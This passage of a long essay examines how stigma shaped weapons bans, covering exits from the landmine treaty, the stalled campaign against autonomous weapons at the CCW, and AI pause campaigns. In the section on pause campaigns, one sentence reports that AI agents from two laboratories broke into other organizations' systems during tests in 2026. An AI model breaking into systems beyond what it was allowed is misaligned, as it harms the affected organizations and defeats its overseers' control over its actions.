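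Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it announced a "suspension" instead, and that wording does not necessarily show that it was reluctant to break with the treaty.

| Decision | Stated reason | What the government still promised |
|---|---|---|
| The United States sends cluster shells to Ukraine, July 2023 | Both countries were short of ordinary shells | The transfer was exceptional |
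| The United States sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, November and December 2024 | Ukraine needed to slow Russian infantry | A "limited exception", using mines that destroy or disarm themselves |
| Ukraine "suspends" the landmine treaty, July 2025 | Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an advantage | The suspension would last only as long as the war |
| The Baltic states and Poland leave the landmine treaty, December 2025 to February 2026 | The threat from Russia | Respect for the laws of war, including the protection of civilians |
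| The United States lifts its general restriction on antipersonnel mines, December 2025 | Mines are a "force multiplier" in a dangerous world | Only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days |
| Finland leaves the landmine treaty, January 2026 | Defense needs in a worsened security environment | Continued commitment to the treaty's humanitarian aims |

Finland made its promise in an official statement that appears in Counter-IED Report's *Finland’s planned exit from landmine ban draws sharp criticism from Amnesty*. Finnish leaders have also said the mines would stay in storage in peacetime, according to a Politico story relayed by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва in *Финляндия планирует нарастить арсенал противопехотных мин*.

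Lithuania separately decided in July 2024 to leave the cluster munition treaty, citing the security situation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its exit became final in March 2025. No other member has left the treaty.

### Did the stigma fail?

Leaving the landmine treaty was politically easy. According to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*, the Finnish parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and the defense minister called mines a defensive weapon especially suited to Finland's terrain. The armed forces then began buying mines and training with them as part of their regular engineering projects, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. The five governments had acted at almost the same time, so none had to face criticism alone.

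The criticism was also mild. Human Rights Watch (2025) had called on governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. At the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva that December, members expressed "regret" and spoke of a "setback", and some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. The members were firmer about Ukraine, stating that the treaty does not allow suspension.

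American policy also changed quickly. According to the Stimson Center, a research group in Washington, the United States had used only one antipersonnel mine since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. In June 2022 the Biden administration aligned its policy on using them with the treaty's main provisions, except in Korea (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*). The shipments to Ukraine broke the administration's own rules. Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin defended this exception by saying the Ukrainians needed to slow the Russian advance. About a year later a new administration dropped the 2022 policy.

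The realists' best evidence is geographic. Five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia have left the landmine treaty. The sixth, Norway, hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and has only a short Arctic border to defend.

The stigma may then have held only in countries far from danger. The cluster munition figures partly support this. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use by any member of the treaty since governments adopted it in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapon between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and none of them had joined. The 2026 list of states that make the weapon, or reserve the right to, includes 18 states, according to the aid group Humanity & Inclusion. Petrova's 2024 figure was 16. The additions are Myanmar and Ukraine, and no treaty member is on the list. But few members have faced an invasion, and governments that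 expected to need the weapon mostly stayed out.

Sweden is harder to fit into this account. It is close to Russia, its defense is tied to Finland's, and it interprets the landmine treaty strictly. Savolainen expects this to make cooperation between the two armies particularly difficult, since Finland now plans to lay mines and Sweden's obligations limit what its soldiers can do alongside Finnish troops. If Sweden keeps to its strict interpretation, it will be accepting a military disadvantage to uphold the treaty.

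### A higher price of return

Petrova thinks the way governments broke the rules shows that the rules still mattered. The United States took more than a year to approve sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, debated the decision in public and justified it as exceptional, although no treaty bound either country. A government that saw nothing wrong with the weapon would presumably have sent it like any other ammunition.

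Excuses for violations are some evidence that a norm has force, but this argument can make the norm's influence impossible to refute, because compliance and excused violations would both count as evidence for it. Excuses are also easy to make. The three years between Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the European withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty might show reluctance to abandon the norm, or only that armies needed time to learn from the war. Russian minefields had become a serious obstacle to Ukrainian operations, which made mines look more effective than they had in the 1990s.

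Limits on what soldiers may do are more convincing evidence of stigma than excuses are. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the new American guidance on December 2, 2025, and the US Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) published it in full in its *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025). The guidance sets no geographic limits on mines, lets regional commanders approve their use, and allows stockpiled mines to be destroyed only if they are unsafe or no longer work. But commanders may authorize mines only "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disarms it. Soldiers must record where the mines are, take feasible precautions for civilians, and deal with the mines once fighting ends.

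Most of these limits come from the CCW's 1996 mine protocol, a compromise that campaigners had found too weak. The Lieber Institute's *Finland, Territorial Security, and Anti-personnel Mines* (2024), published at West Point, the American military academy, implies that Finland remained bound by this protocol after it left the landmine treaty. The treaty stigmatized every antipersonnel mine. When governments rejected it, the weaker, more technical protocol, which military powers had helped negotiate, was still in force. Realists can answer that the United States kept to the protocol because this required little change, since American forces had already given up long-lasting mines. Petrova adds that self-destructing mines have had reliability problems and are about as hard to clear as the older kind.

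The new policy was supposed to be temporary, and Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until early March 2026, to recommend a permanent one. In April Human Rights Watch was still asking the Pentagon what its policy was, after reports that American aircraft had scattered mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March. The reports concerned anti-vehicle mines, which the landmine treaty does not cover.

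The ban also made it slower and more expensive for European countries to return to mines. Finland plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. That leaves about two years between its exit from the treaty and the first new mine. Finland had destroyed its old stock, and most of the world's former manufacturers had stopped making mines, so it could not simply buy them from an existing supplier. Lithuania and Poland also plan new production. Stigma helped to eliminate stockpiles and close factories in the 1990s and 2000s, and those effects lasted after politicians stopped feeling embarrassed about mines.

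Campaigners are still trying to make buying mines more politically damaging. Perttula (2026) reports in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* that in October 2026 one organization wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), the research group Action on Armed Violence warned of the danger to civilians. Zaghloul's title suggests that critics can also cite the mines against Finland in unrelated diplomacy.

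Petrova suspects that campaigners had eased the pressure somewhat. In recent years, she writes, many of their organizations have concentrated on contributing expertise and supporting negotiations. She thinks they now need to refocus the debate on humanitarian consequences and contest military arguments again. She offers no comparison showing that a louder campaign would have kept the five countries in the treaty, and given the votes in Helsinki, it probably would not have.

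### Campaigns that failed or never began

Most of what researchers know about stigma comes from weapons that governments banned, and this can mislead them. Suppose campaigners try to shame the owners of ten weapons, and governments ban the three that their armies value least. Someone who studies only those three will find that shaming came before every ban and conclude that it works, even though it failed in the other seven cases.

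The campaign to tighten the rules on incendiary weapons has so far failed. The CCW has restricted these weapons since 1980, and Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2009 to close two gaps. The rules cover only weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so they miss white phosphorus, which armies use mainly for smoke but which also causes severe burns. They are also looser for weapons fired from the ground than for those dropped from aircraft. Cuba and Russia blocked even informal consultations in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Photographs of burns are as disturbing as photographs of mine victims, so a lack of horror does not explain the failure. White phosphorus is useful to armies, which fits the realist account. But the talks have also stayed in a forum where one country's objection can block a decision, and no government has started separate treaty talks, as Canada did for mines.

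A campaign against depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armor-piercing shells, has not produced a treaty. Armies value the shells against tanks. The evidence of long-term harm to civilians is also disputed, so campaigners lacked the clear victims they had with landmines. Either the shells' military value or the difficulty of stigmatizing them could explain the failure, so the case does little to show which was responsible.

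Comparing campaigns against cluster munitions over time is more useful, because the weapon stays the same while the campaign changes. During the Vietnam War, critics mostly argued that the bomblets caused soldiers unnecessary suffering. American and British experts disputed the claim that they were indiscriminate, and the weapon fell off the diplomatic agenda in the 1970s. Campaigners discussed it again in the early 1990s but chose to concentrate on landmines. The ban came in 2008, after campaigners had built their case on harm to civilians and moved the talks out of the CCW. The new argument and forum may have mattered, not just the weapon's usefulness. But armies also had less to lose by then, because the massed Soviet tanks that the weapon suited so well were gone, so the case cannot show how much each change contributed.

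The political scientist Charli Carpenter also found that a few organizations, above all the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, strongly influence which weapons get a campaign. Once one or two of them take up an issue, others follow, and if they decline, the issue tends to make little progress. If these organizations favor issues on which they expect to win, their record will overstate how well their tactics work. A weapon that armies refuse to discuss may never get the photographs, survivors' speeches and slogans whose effect researchers want to measure.

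Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) challenge Carpenter's account in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, a study of six disarmament campaigns based on website links, interviews and campaigners' careers. They found a looser network than Carpenter described, in which professionals move between organizations and take their expertise with them. New campaigns tend to start when people and money become available, or when organizations compete to be first on an issue. That competition sometimes produces campaigns with too little funding or political support to succeed.

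If they are right, the selection bias is smaller than Carpenter's work implies, because campaigners do not reliably pick the easy targets. But all six of their cases are campaigns that were launched, so their sample still leaves out weapons that nobody campaigned against. Their main puzzle is the campaign against killer robots, which an organization looking for an easy win would hardly have chosen. It began in 2013 without victims, a simple message or a government sponsor, when two other weapons campaigns were already competing for attention.

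## What has the campaign against killer robots achieved?

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. Its central message, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, has hardly changed since. Landmine campaigners got a treaty within five years of their launch. On November 21, 2026, in the fourteenth year of the campaign against killer robots, the parties to the CCW agreed to spend two more years drafting rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

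### Getting onto the agenda

The academics who first opposed military robots spent several years talking mostly to other experts. Governments began to take notice after Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012 and helped launch the campaign. In the summer of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council. Governments discussed them at the General Assembly that autumn, and the CCW held its first expert meeting on them in 2014. After three meetings the parties set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017.

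Rosert and Sauer found that governments agreed almost unanimously that civil society had brought the subject of killer robots to the UN. This is the campaign's clearest achievement, and few disarmament campaigns can claim credit for a result with so little dispute.

The campaign always combined moral pressure with expertise. The term "killer robots" was meant to make a whole class of weapons sound disgraceful, and news reports usually included a picture of the Terminator. The Future of Life Institute, which works alongside the campaign but does not belong to it, led production of "Slaughterbots", a widely watched video about swarms of small killer drones. Campaigners also ran expert panels for diplomats, wrote memoranda on robotics and law, and lobbied in national capitals. By May 2020 the coalition had 160 member organizations in 66 countries, and governments from the Global South routinely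 acknowledged its influence on the Geneva talks.

Support for new law grew slowly at first, then quickly. In March 2020, 30 CCW parties backed the call for a ban. Most were from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member. In November 2026 Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a binding instrument could permit far more than a ban would, and JURIST describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Even so, these differences are too small to explain all of the growth.

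Some powerful governments also made statements that campaigners could later hold them to. President Emmanuel Macron told an interviewer in 2018 that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons and that a human should make the final decision to fire. German coalition agreements in 2013 and 2018 called for a ban. In 2018 China made statements that some observers took as support for banning the use of such weapons, though not their development. None of these governments then led negotiations for a ban treaty, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions.

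### What the UN votes measured

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Its disarmament committee approved the text on November 1, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that 152 states voted for it in the full Assembly, and that 166 voted for a resolution on the same subject the following year.

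A United Nations summary of the December 2024 vote lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opposed and 15 states as abstaining. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6 a year later, with 7 abstentions. Support has been flat since 2024, with 163 votes in October 2026. Between 2024 and 2025 abstentions fell by about half and the number of opponents doubled, which suggests that states that had abstained were choosing sides. The United States did not vote against in 2024, but two years later it was one of the main obstacles in Geneva.

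These resolutions required little of the states that voted for them. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 text listed dangers such as an arms race, a lower threshold for war and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It did not itself start negotiations, so a government could support it without wanting a treaty. At least 65 of the 163 states that voted yes in October 2026 were missing from the campaign's list of 98 states three weeks later.

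### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In August the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In early September the expert group agreed on a text. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced the consensus of 128 states, calling it positive news (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

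Three weeks later the Washington Post reported how the experts had reached the draft agreement. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays the Post's report, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day. The deleted passages required weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably", asked users to take ethics into account, and provided for a human to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Tan's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. Tan also reports that the two delegations brought about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many people as the others had, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

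The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of its objections to the rules of procedure. A clear majority still backed the seven states' proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group founded by Beatrice Fihn, who used to run ICAN, so he openly favors a treaty.

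| When | What the draft offered |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements |
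| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

By two in the morning the majority had given up its main demand, a promise of a treaty, but Russia still objected to the verb in the draft. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. Under the final decision, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide its legal form only after they have drafted it.

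Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Reuters). Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Because Russia objected most stubbornly, the American delegation never had to show whether it would have blocked the two o'clock text alone.

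The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, agreed, though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Fihn said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

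### A landmine campaign for a different kind of weapon

Rosert and Sauer had warned in 2020 that the strategy was unlikely to work. They argued that campaigners had modeled it on the landmine campaign, even though autonomous weapons had no clear boundary and there were no photographs of victims. The borrowed legal argument was also weak. Landmine campaigners said that mines could not tell a civilian from a soldier, and that would always be true. The campaign against killer robots said the same of autonomous weapons, but better sensors and software might make a machine at least as good as a remote operator at telling them apart. If that happened, the campaign would lose its main argument just as the weapons became more useful.

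Autonomous weapons do not clearly violate existing law. Even opponents accept that an army could use one lawfully in some settings, such as against a military target far from any civilians. The weapons do violate the idea of meaningful human control, which many governments endorse but no treaty requires.

Rosert and Sauer therefore proposed three changes. The first was to put human dignity at the center of the case. If it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill someone, better technology does not make it right. They also expected the public to react more viscerally to this argument than to one about error rates.

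The campaign also replaced the demand for a ban with a proposed duty to keep the use of force under human control. Nobody can list every weapon that might run autonomously, but a treaty could require human control whatever the weapon. Governments would then argue about how much control is enough instead of which machines count as robots.

The third was to stay in the CCW and challenge its practice of deciding by consensus. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that the convention does not strictly require consensus, so in theory the parties could vote.

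The campaign largely adopted the second proposal, starting with a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty, before the article came out. The website menu above Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* now describes the campaign's policy as a call for new international law "to ensure human control over force". But the campaign still called for prohibitions, and after the November conference it complained that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous systems that target people.

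Dignity has become more prominent as well. The same website has a section on "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data by machines. This partly returns to the campaign's original message about life-and-death decisions. Campaigners still cite harm to civilians, as they did in November, and they have kept the name "killer robots", which Rosert and Sauer thought made the danger sound futuristic.

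The proposal for majority voting was not adopted. Frustrated campaigners talked about leaving the CCW instead, and the November decision requires the experts to work by consensus. Majority voting might have achieved less than expected, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have lost a vote and ignored the result. The benefit would have been a treaty with the UN's standing, but voting risked driving the largest military powers out of the forum.

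### Was the stigma too strong?

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), of Charles University in Prague, make a harsher criticism in *When stigmatization does not work*. They share the campaign's ethical aims but argue that its success at spreading alarm held it back. They call this problem over-securitization. In political science, to securitize something is to persuade an audience that it is a threat requiring urgent action.

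They describe two mechanisms, hybridization and grafting. Hybridization broadened the coalition by bringing in Nobel laureates, technology workers and UN officials. Grafting increased fear of the new weapons by associating them with things people already dreaded, especially the robots of science fiction. Both worked as publicity, but they required the campaign to simplify a complicated technology, and the simplified version was easier for opponents to dismiss. Governments could say that the Terminator did not exist and that a treaty was premature. Rosert and Sauer had noticed the same excuse, and Sweden had encountered it with blinding lasers in the 1980s.

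Solovyeva and Hynek sort weapons on two scales to show differences between weapons that the slogan "killer robots" obscures. The first is how much of an attack the weapon carries out by itself, from finding a target to hitting it, and the second is how far it adapts to what it learns instead of following a fixed script. A landmine scores high on the first scale and very low on the second, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Israel's Harpy drone loiters for hours until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. Solovyeva and Hynek class it as scripted and aimed at equipment, and therefore leave it out of their definition of autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer count it as fully autonomous, so the two pairs disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in service.

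The campaign now describes weapons more as engineers do. By 2021 it had mostly dropped the word "fully" from "fully autonomous weapons" and described weapons that, once activated, can apply force for a time without further human approval, with sensors determining the exact target, time and place. That definition is less frightening and covers weapons that armies already own.

Stigma may not have been the main obstacle. Solovyeva and Hynek compare the campaign with three campaigns that won bans in under a decade, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the weapon's value or the forum's voting rule. Landmine and cluster munition campaigners also escaped the consensus rule by leaving the CCW, which the killer robots campaign has not done. Opponents can no longer credibly dismiss the weapons as imaginary, yet their opposition has not softened. In November 2026,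 Russia and the United States relied on other arguments.

They suggest a quieter expert debate aimed at the minimum everyone can agree on, which is close to what the CCW has done since 2014. They also concede that a simple and alarming message may have been the only way to get a ban quickly. In this account, the fear that campaigners needed to get a hearing also made their case easier to dismiss.

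### Or were the talks too technical?

Many campaigners make the opposite charge, that discussing definitions gave military powers a respectable way to do nothing. They have described the process as going slow and aiming low. The expert group's early mandates support their view. Year after year, governments told the group to discuss the subject and report back, not to prepare a treaty. In November 2019 they went slightly further and told it to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework".

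The discussions produced a shared working definition of killer robots, which replaced the early arguments about free will. The wording came from official American doctrine, and both the Red Cross and the campaign adopted it. Without some agreement of this kind, a majority of states would have had little to rally around.

But the September session showed how easily this kind of progress can be undone. Experts had spent years working out what reliability and human review should mean, and two delegations removed the resulting provisions in a day. Tan reports that a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons contained several similar provisions, including the use of human judgment to check weapons. American diplomats in Geneva were therefore resisting rules much like those their own armed forces had operated under. Neither technical ignorance nor vague definitions can explain their objections.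 President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June, and the diplomats may have wanted to keep its contents open. By late September the government had not published a new version.

In the last argument in November, Russia objected to a verb and to the mention of prohibitions, so that dispute was not about definitions either. Definitions probably did take up time in the first years, when the United States was less opposed to a UN process than it is now, and that may be the most serious form of the criticism. But a treaty might not have been possible in 2016, since only a small minority of states was asking for one.

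### Do the words matter to the public?

If science fiction language damaged the campaign, we might expect ordinary people to respond to it differently from neutral language. Charli Carpenter tested this a few weeks after the launch, in a survey described in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013). YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans between May 10 and 12, 2013, matched to the population on traits such as age, race, income, party and military service. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". An earlier question varied the wording in the same way, between weapons and "lethal robots".

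The wording made almost no difference, Carpenter reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 percent of respondents opposed such weapons, nearly 40 percent strongly, and 53 percent supported the campaign for a ban. Carpenter (2013) noted in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that respondents with military ties were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. She concluded that people disliked the idea of taking humans out of the decision, whatever the weapons were called.

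The survey could have missed a modest effect. Its margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample, but about 6 points for a comparison between two groups of 500. It also measured public opinion, whereas Solovyeva and Hynek worry mostly about officials who want a reason to dismiss the campaign. Those officials could ridicule the slogan even if it has no effect on voters.

Kevin Young and Carpenter later found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but they found no sign that popular culture references in campaign messages changed opinion overall. The first result is a correlation, and people who fear machines may also choose different films. Together the studies suggest that the Terminator had shaped public opinion long before the campaign used it.

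Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, doubted that public opposition to autonomous weapons was strong. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016), he used survey experiments in which some respondents read that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others read that they were not. He argued that opposition depends on context, and that people become more willing to use the weapons when they would protect American troops.

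Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only considerations that favor autonomous weapons. She said he had left out concerns that her own respondents had volunteered, such as civilian deaths, robots going out of control and a greater likelihood of war. Horowitz answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that telling some people the weapons were no more effective than other weapons hardly biased his study in the autonomous weapons' favor, though he acknowledged he had not included every condition. He also questioned her reliance on open-ended answers, because people often cannot put their moral attitudes into words.

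The dispute over method mattered legally because the laws of war refer to the "dictates of the public conscience", and campaigners cite public opposition as a reason to regard the weapons as unlawful. Opposition that changes with the scenario is a weaker basis for that claim. The two sets of findings are compatible, however. A majority can dislike a weapon in general and accept it when told that it would save soldiers on their own side, much as Americans liked the nuclear ban treaty until they read an objection to it.

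A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested some of the worries Carpenter had raised. A large sample of Americans considered accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of death by machine. Their attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone they thought these were compared with human-operated ones. This fits Rosert and Sauer's fear that a case against the weapons based on their errors will weaken as the technology improves.

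### Voluntary rules and weapons already in use

The United States has promoted voluntary standards as the alternative to a treaty. In February 2023 it published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and more than fifty governments later endorsed it. They promised to keep military AI within the laws of war, test it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no way to check whether governments comply.

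Supporters of a non-binding promise can say that it at least involves governments with advanced armies, which a treaty might not. It can also spread habits of testing and oversight without Russia's agreement. But a government can change its mind without breaking any law, and the American position has changed. At its 2025 session the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. The resolution did little more than arrange informal exchanges of views in Geneva, so the governments that opposed it were not just holding out for softer rules.

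Weapons with some autonomy were in service before the campaign began. Missile defenses such as the Patriot and ship-mounted guns such as the Phalanx can fire at incoming threats faster than a crew could. They mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, from fixed positions or ships, and campaigners have worried less about them. The newer concern is drones that can choose and attack targets on a battlefield where people are moving.

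Accounts differ on how common these drones are. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Palestinian territories, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, though many of the drones in these wars have human pilots. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some instances but were not yet widespread. Their claim is more modest and probably more reliable, since campaigners have good reason to stress the urgency of the problem.

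AI is already common at an earlier stage of the attack, when militaries identify targets. The Washington Post reported in September that the American military used a commercial chatbot to find nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. If a person approves each strike, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the CCW's working definition. But a person with that many targets to check in a day may have little time for each. The clause on human review that disappeared in September would have addressed this problem, which a ban on robots that fire by themselves would leave in place.

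### A treaty without the big armies

Some observers and former military officials now say that governments should be prepared to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to do this. They estimated that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones, before others follow in large numbers. The campaign now has the support of 98 states, about half of the total. Norway began the talks on cluster munitions after only 25 states had backed a declaration in the CCW.

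The supporters lack a government willing to host the talks and accept that this will annoy its allies. Any of the seven states behind the November proposal could try. Austria has the longest record on the issue, and Brazil and Mexico would bring influence from outside Europe.

A separate treaty would probably not bind the countries that build the most advanced systems. The landmine ban survived without the major powers partly because mines were becoming less important to them, whereas autonomy is becoming more important. A treaty among willing countries could still set a standard for human control and make it awkward for members' armies to buy or share weapons that don't meet it. It might also put pressure on companies and on allies such as France and Germany, whose leaders have already spoken against letting machines decide to kill.

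Leaving now would let Russia and the United States say that the treaty's supporters had abandoned talks they had just agreed to join. Staying until 2028 gives the experts time to write detailed rules that another forum could adopt. But armies will be buying drones during those two years, and any one of the 128 parties can still block the rules from becoming binding at the end.

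## What have AI pause campaigns changed so far?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the "Slaughterbots" video, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no company did. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for a few weeks, shortly after their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into other organizations' systems during tests. It is hard to tell how much campaigners' three years of calls for a pause contributed.

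### The groups and what they condemn

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, took up the letter's idea and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI wants governments to agree on a pause by treaty and keeps its protests legal. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US.

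Two early members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes what followed. In February 2025, police arrested three protesters, including Reichstadter, who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, he joined a hunger strike outside AI companies. Stop AI also targeted people who worried about AI but worked within the system. One protester jumped on stage at a conference and called the chair of the trust that helps govern Anthropic a murderer.

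People from the AI startup Conjecture set up ControlAI in 2023. Instead of holding demonstrations, the group pays for advertising, including a blimp over the British government's AI Safety Summit that year. It has also persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction.

Two later appeals collected signatures from much wider groups. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This was a larger demand than the 2023 letter's, which was for a fixed period. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 appeal by online creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its signers have more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people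 must follow several of them. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

| Campaign | Demand | Main tactics | What it mainly condemns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Signatures of scientists and business leaders | The race between laboratories |
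| PauseAI, since 2023 | A pause on the most powerful general systems, by treaty | Lawful protests, pressure on politicians | The race, and the companies running it |
| ControlAI, since 2023 | Binding limits on superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, advertising | Superintelligence itself |
| Stop AI, since 2024 | A permanent end to the pursuit of human-level general AI | Blockades, hunger strikes | The companies and people who work with them |
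| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public agree to go ahead | Signatures from prominent people | Superintelligence itself |
| Team Human, 2026 | A global slowdown, with controls on AI chips | Appeals by online creators | The race, and the lack of oversight |

Sauer and Reveraert thought that a stigma had to reach a weapon's owner to change anything, but most pause campaigns condemn something more abstract, such as the race to build AI. Each company can then say that it is trapped in the race too and that its rivals would be worse, as Anthropic has long reasoned. Condemning the race also gives executives a reason to support a rule that binds everyone, which a campaign against one company would not. Stop AI condemned the companies directly, and in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement condemning Anthropic by name.

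The campaigners also struggle to keep their message clear. The press often calls them "anti-AI", a label PauseAI rejects because many of its members like technology and object only to the most powerful systems. Transformer amended its guide to say that the groups do not all oppose AI in general.

### Small marches and a worried public

Protests against the AI race grew during 2026 but remained small. PauseAI drew about 300 people to a march in London earlier in the year. On July 11, hundreds walked from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). PauseAI described its London march of November 21 as its largest yet. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout at around 1,000, while the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, put it in the hundreds (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci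 yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

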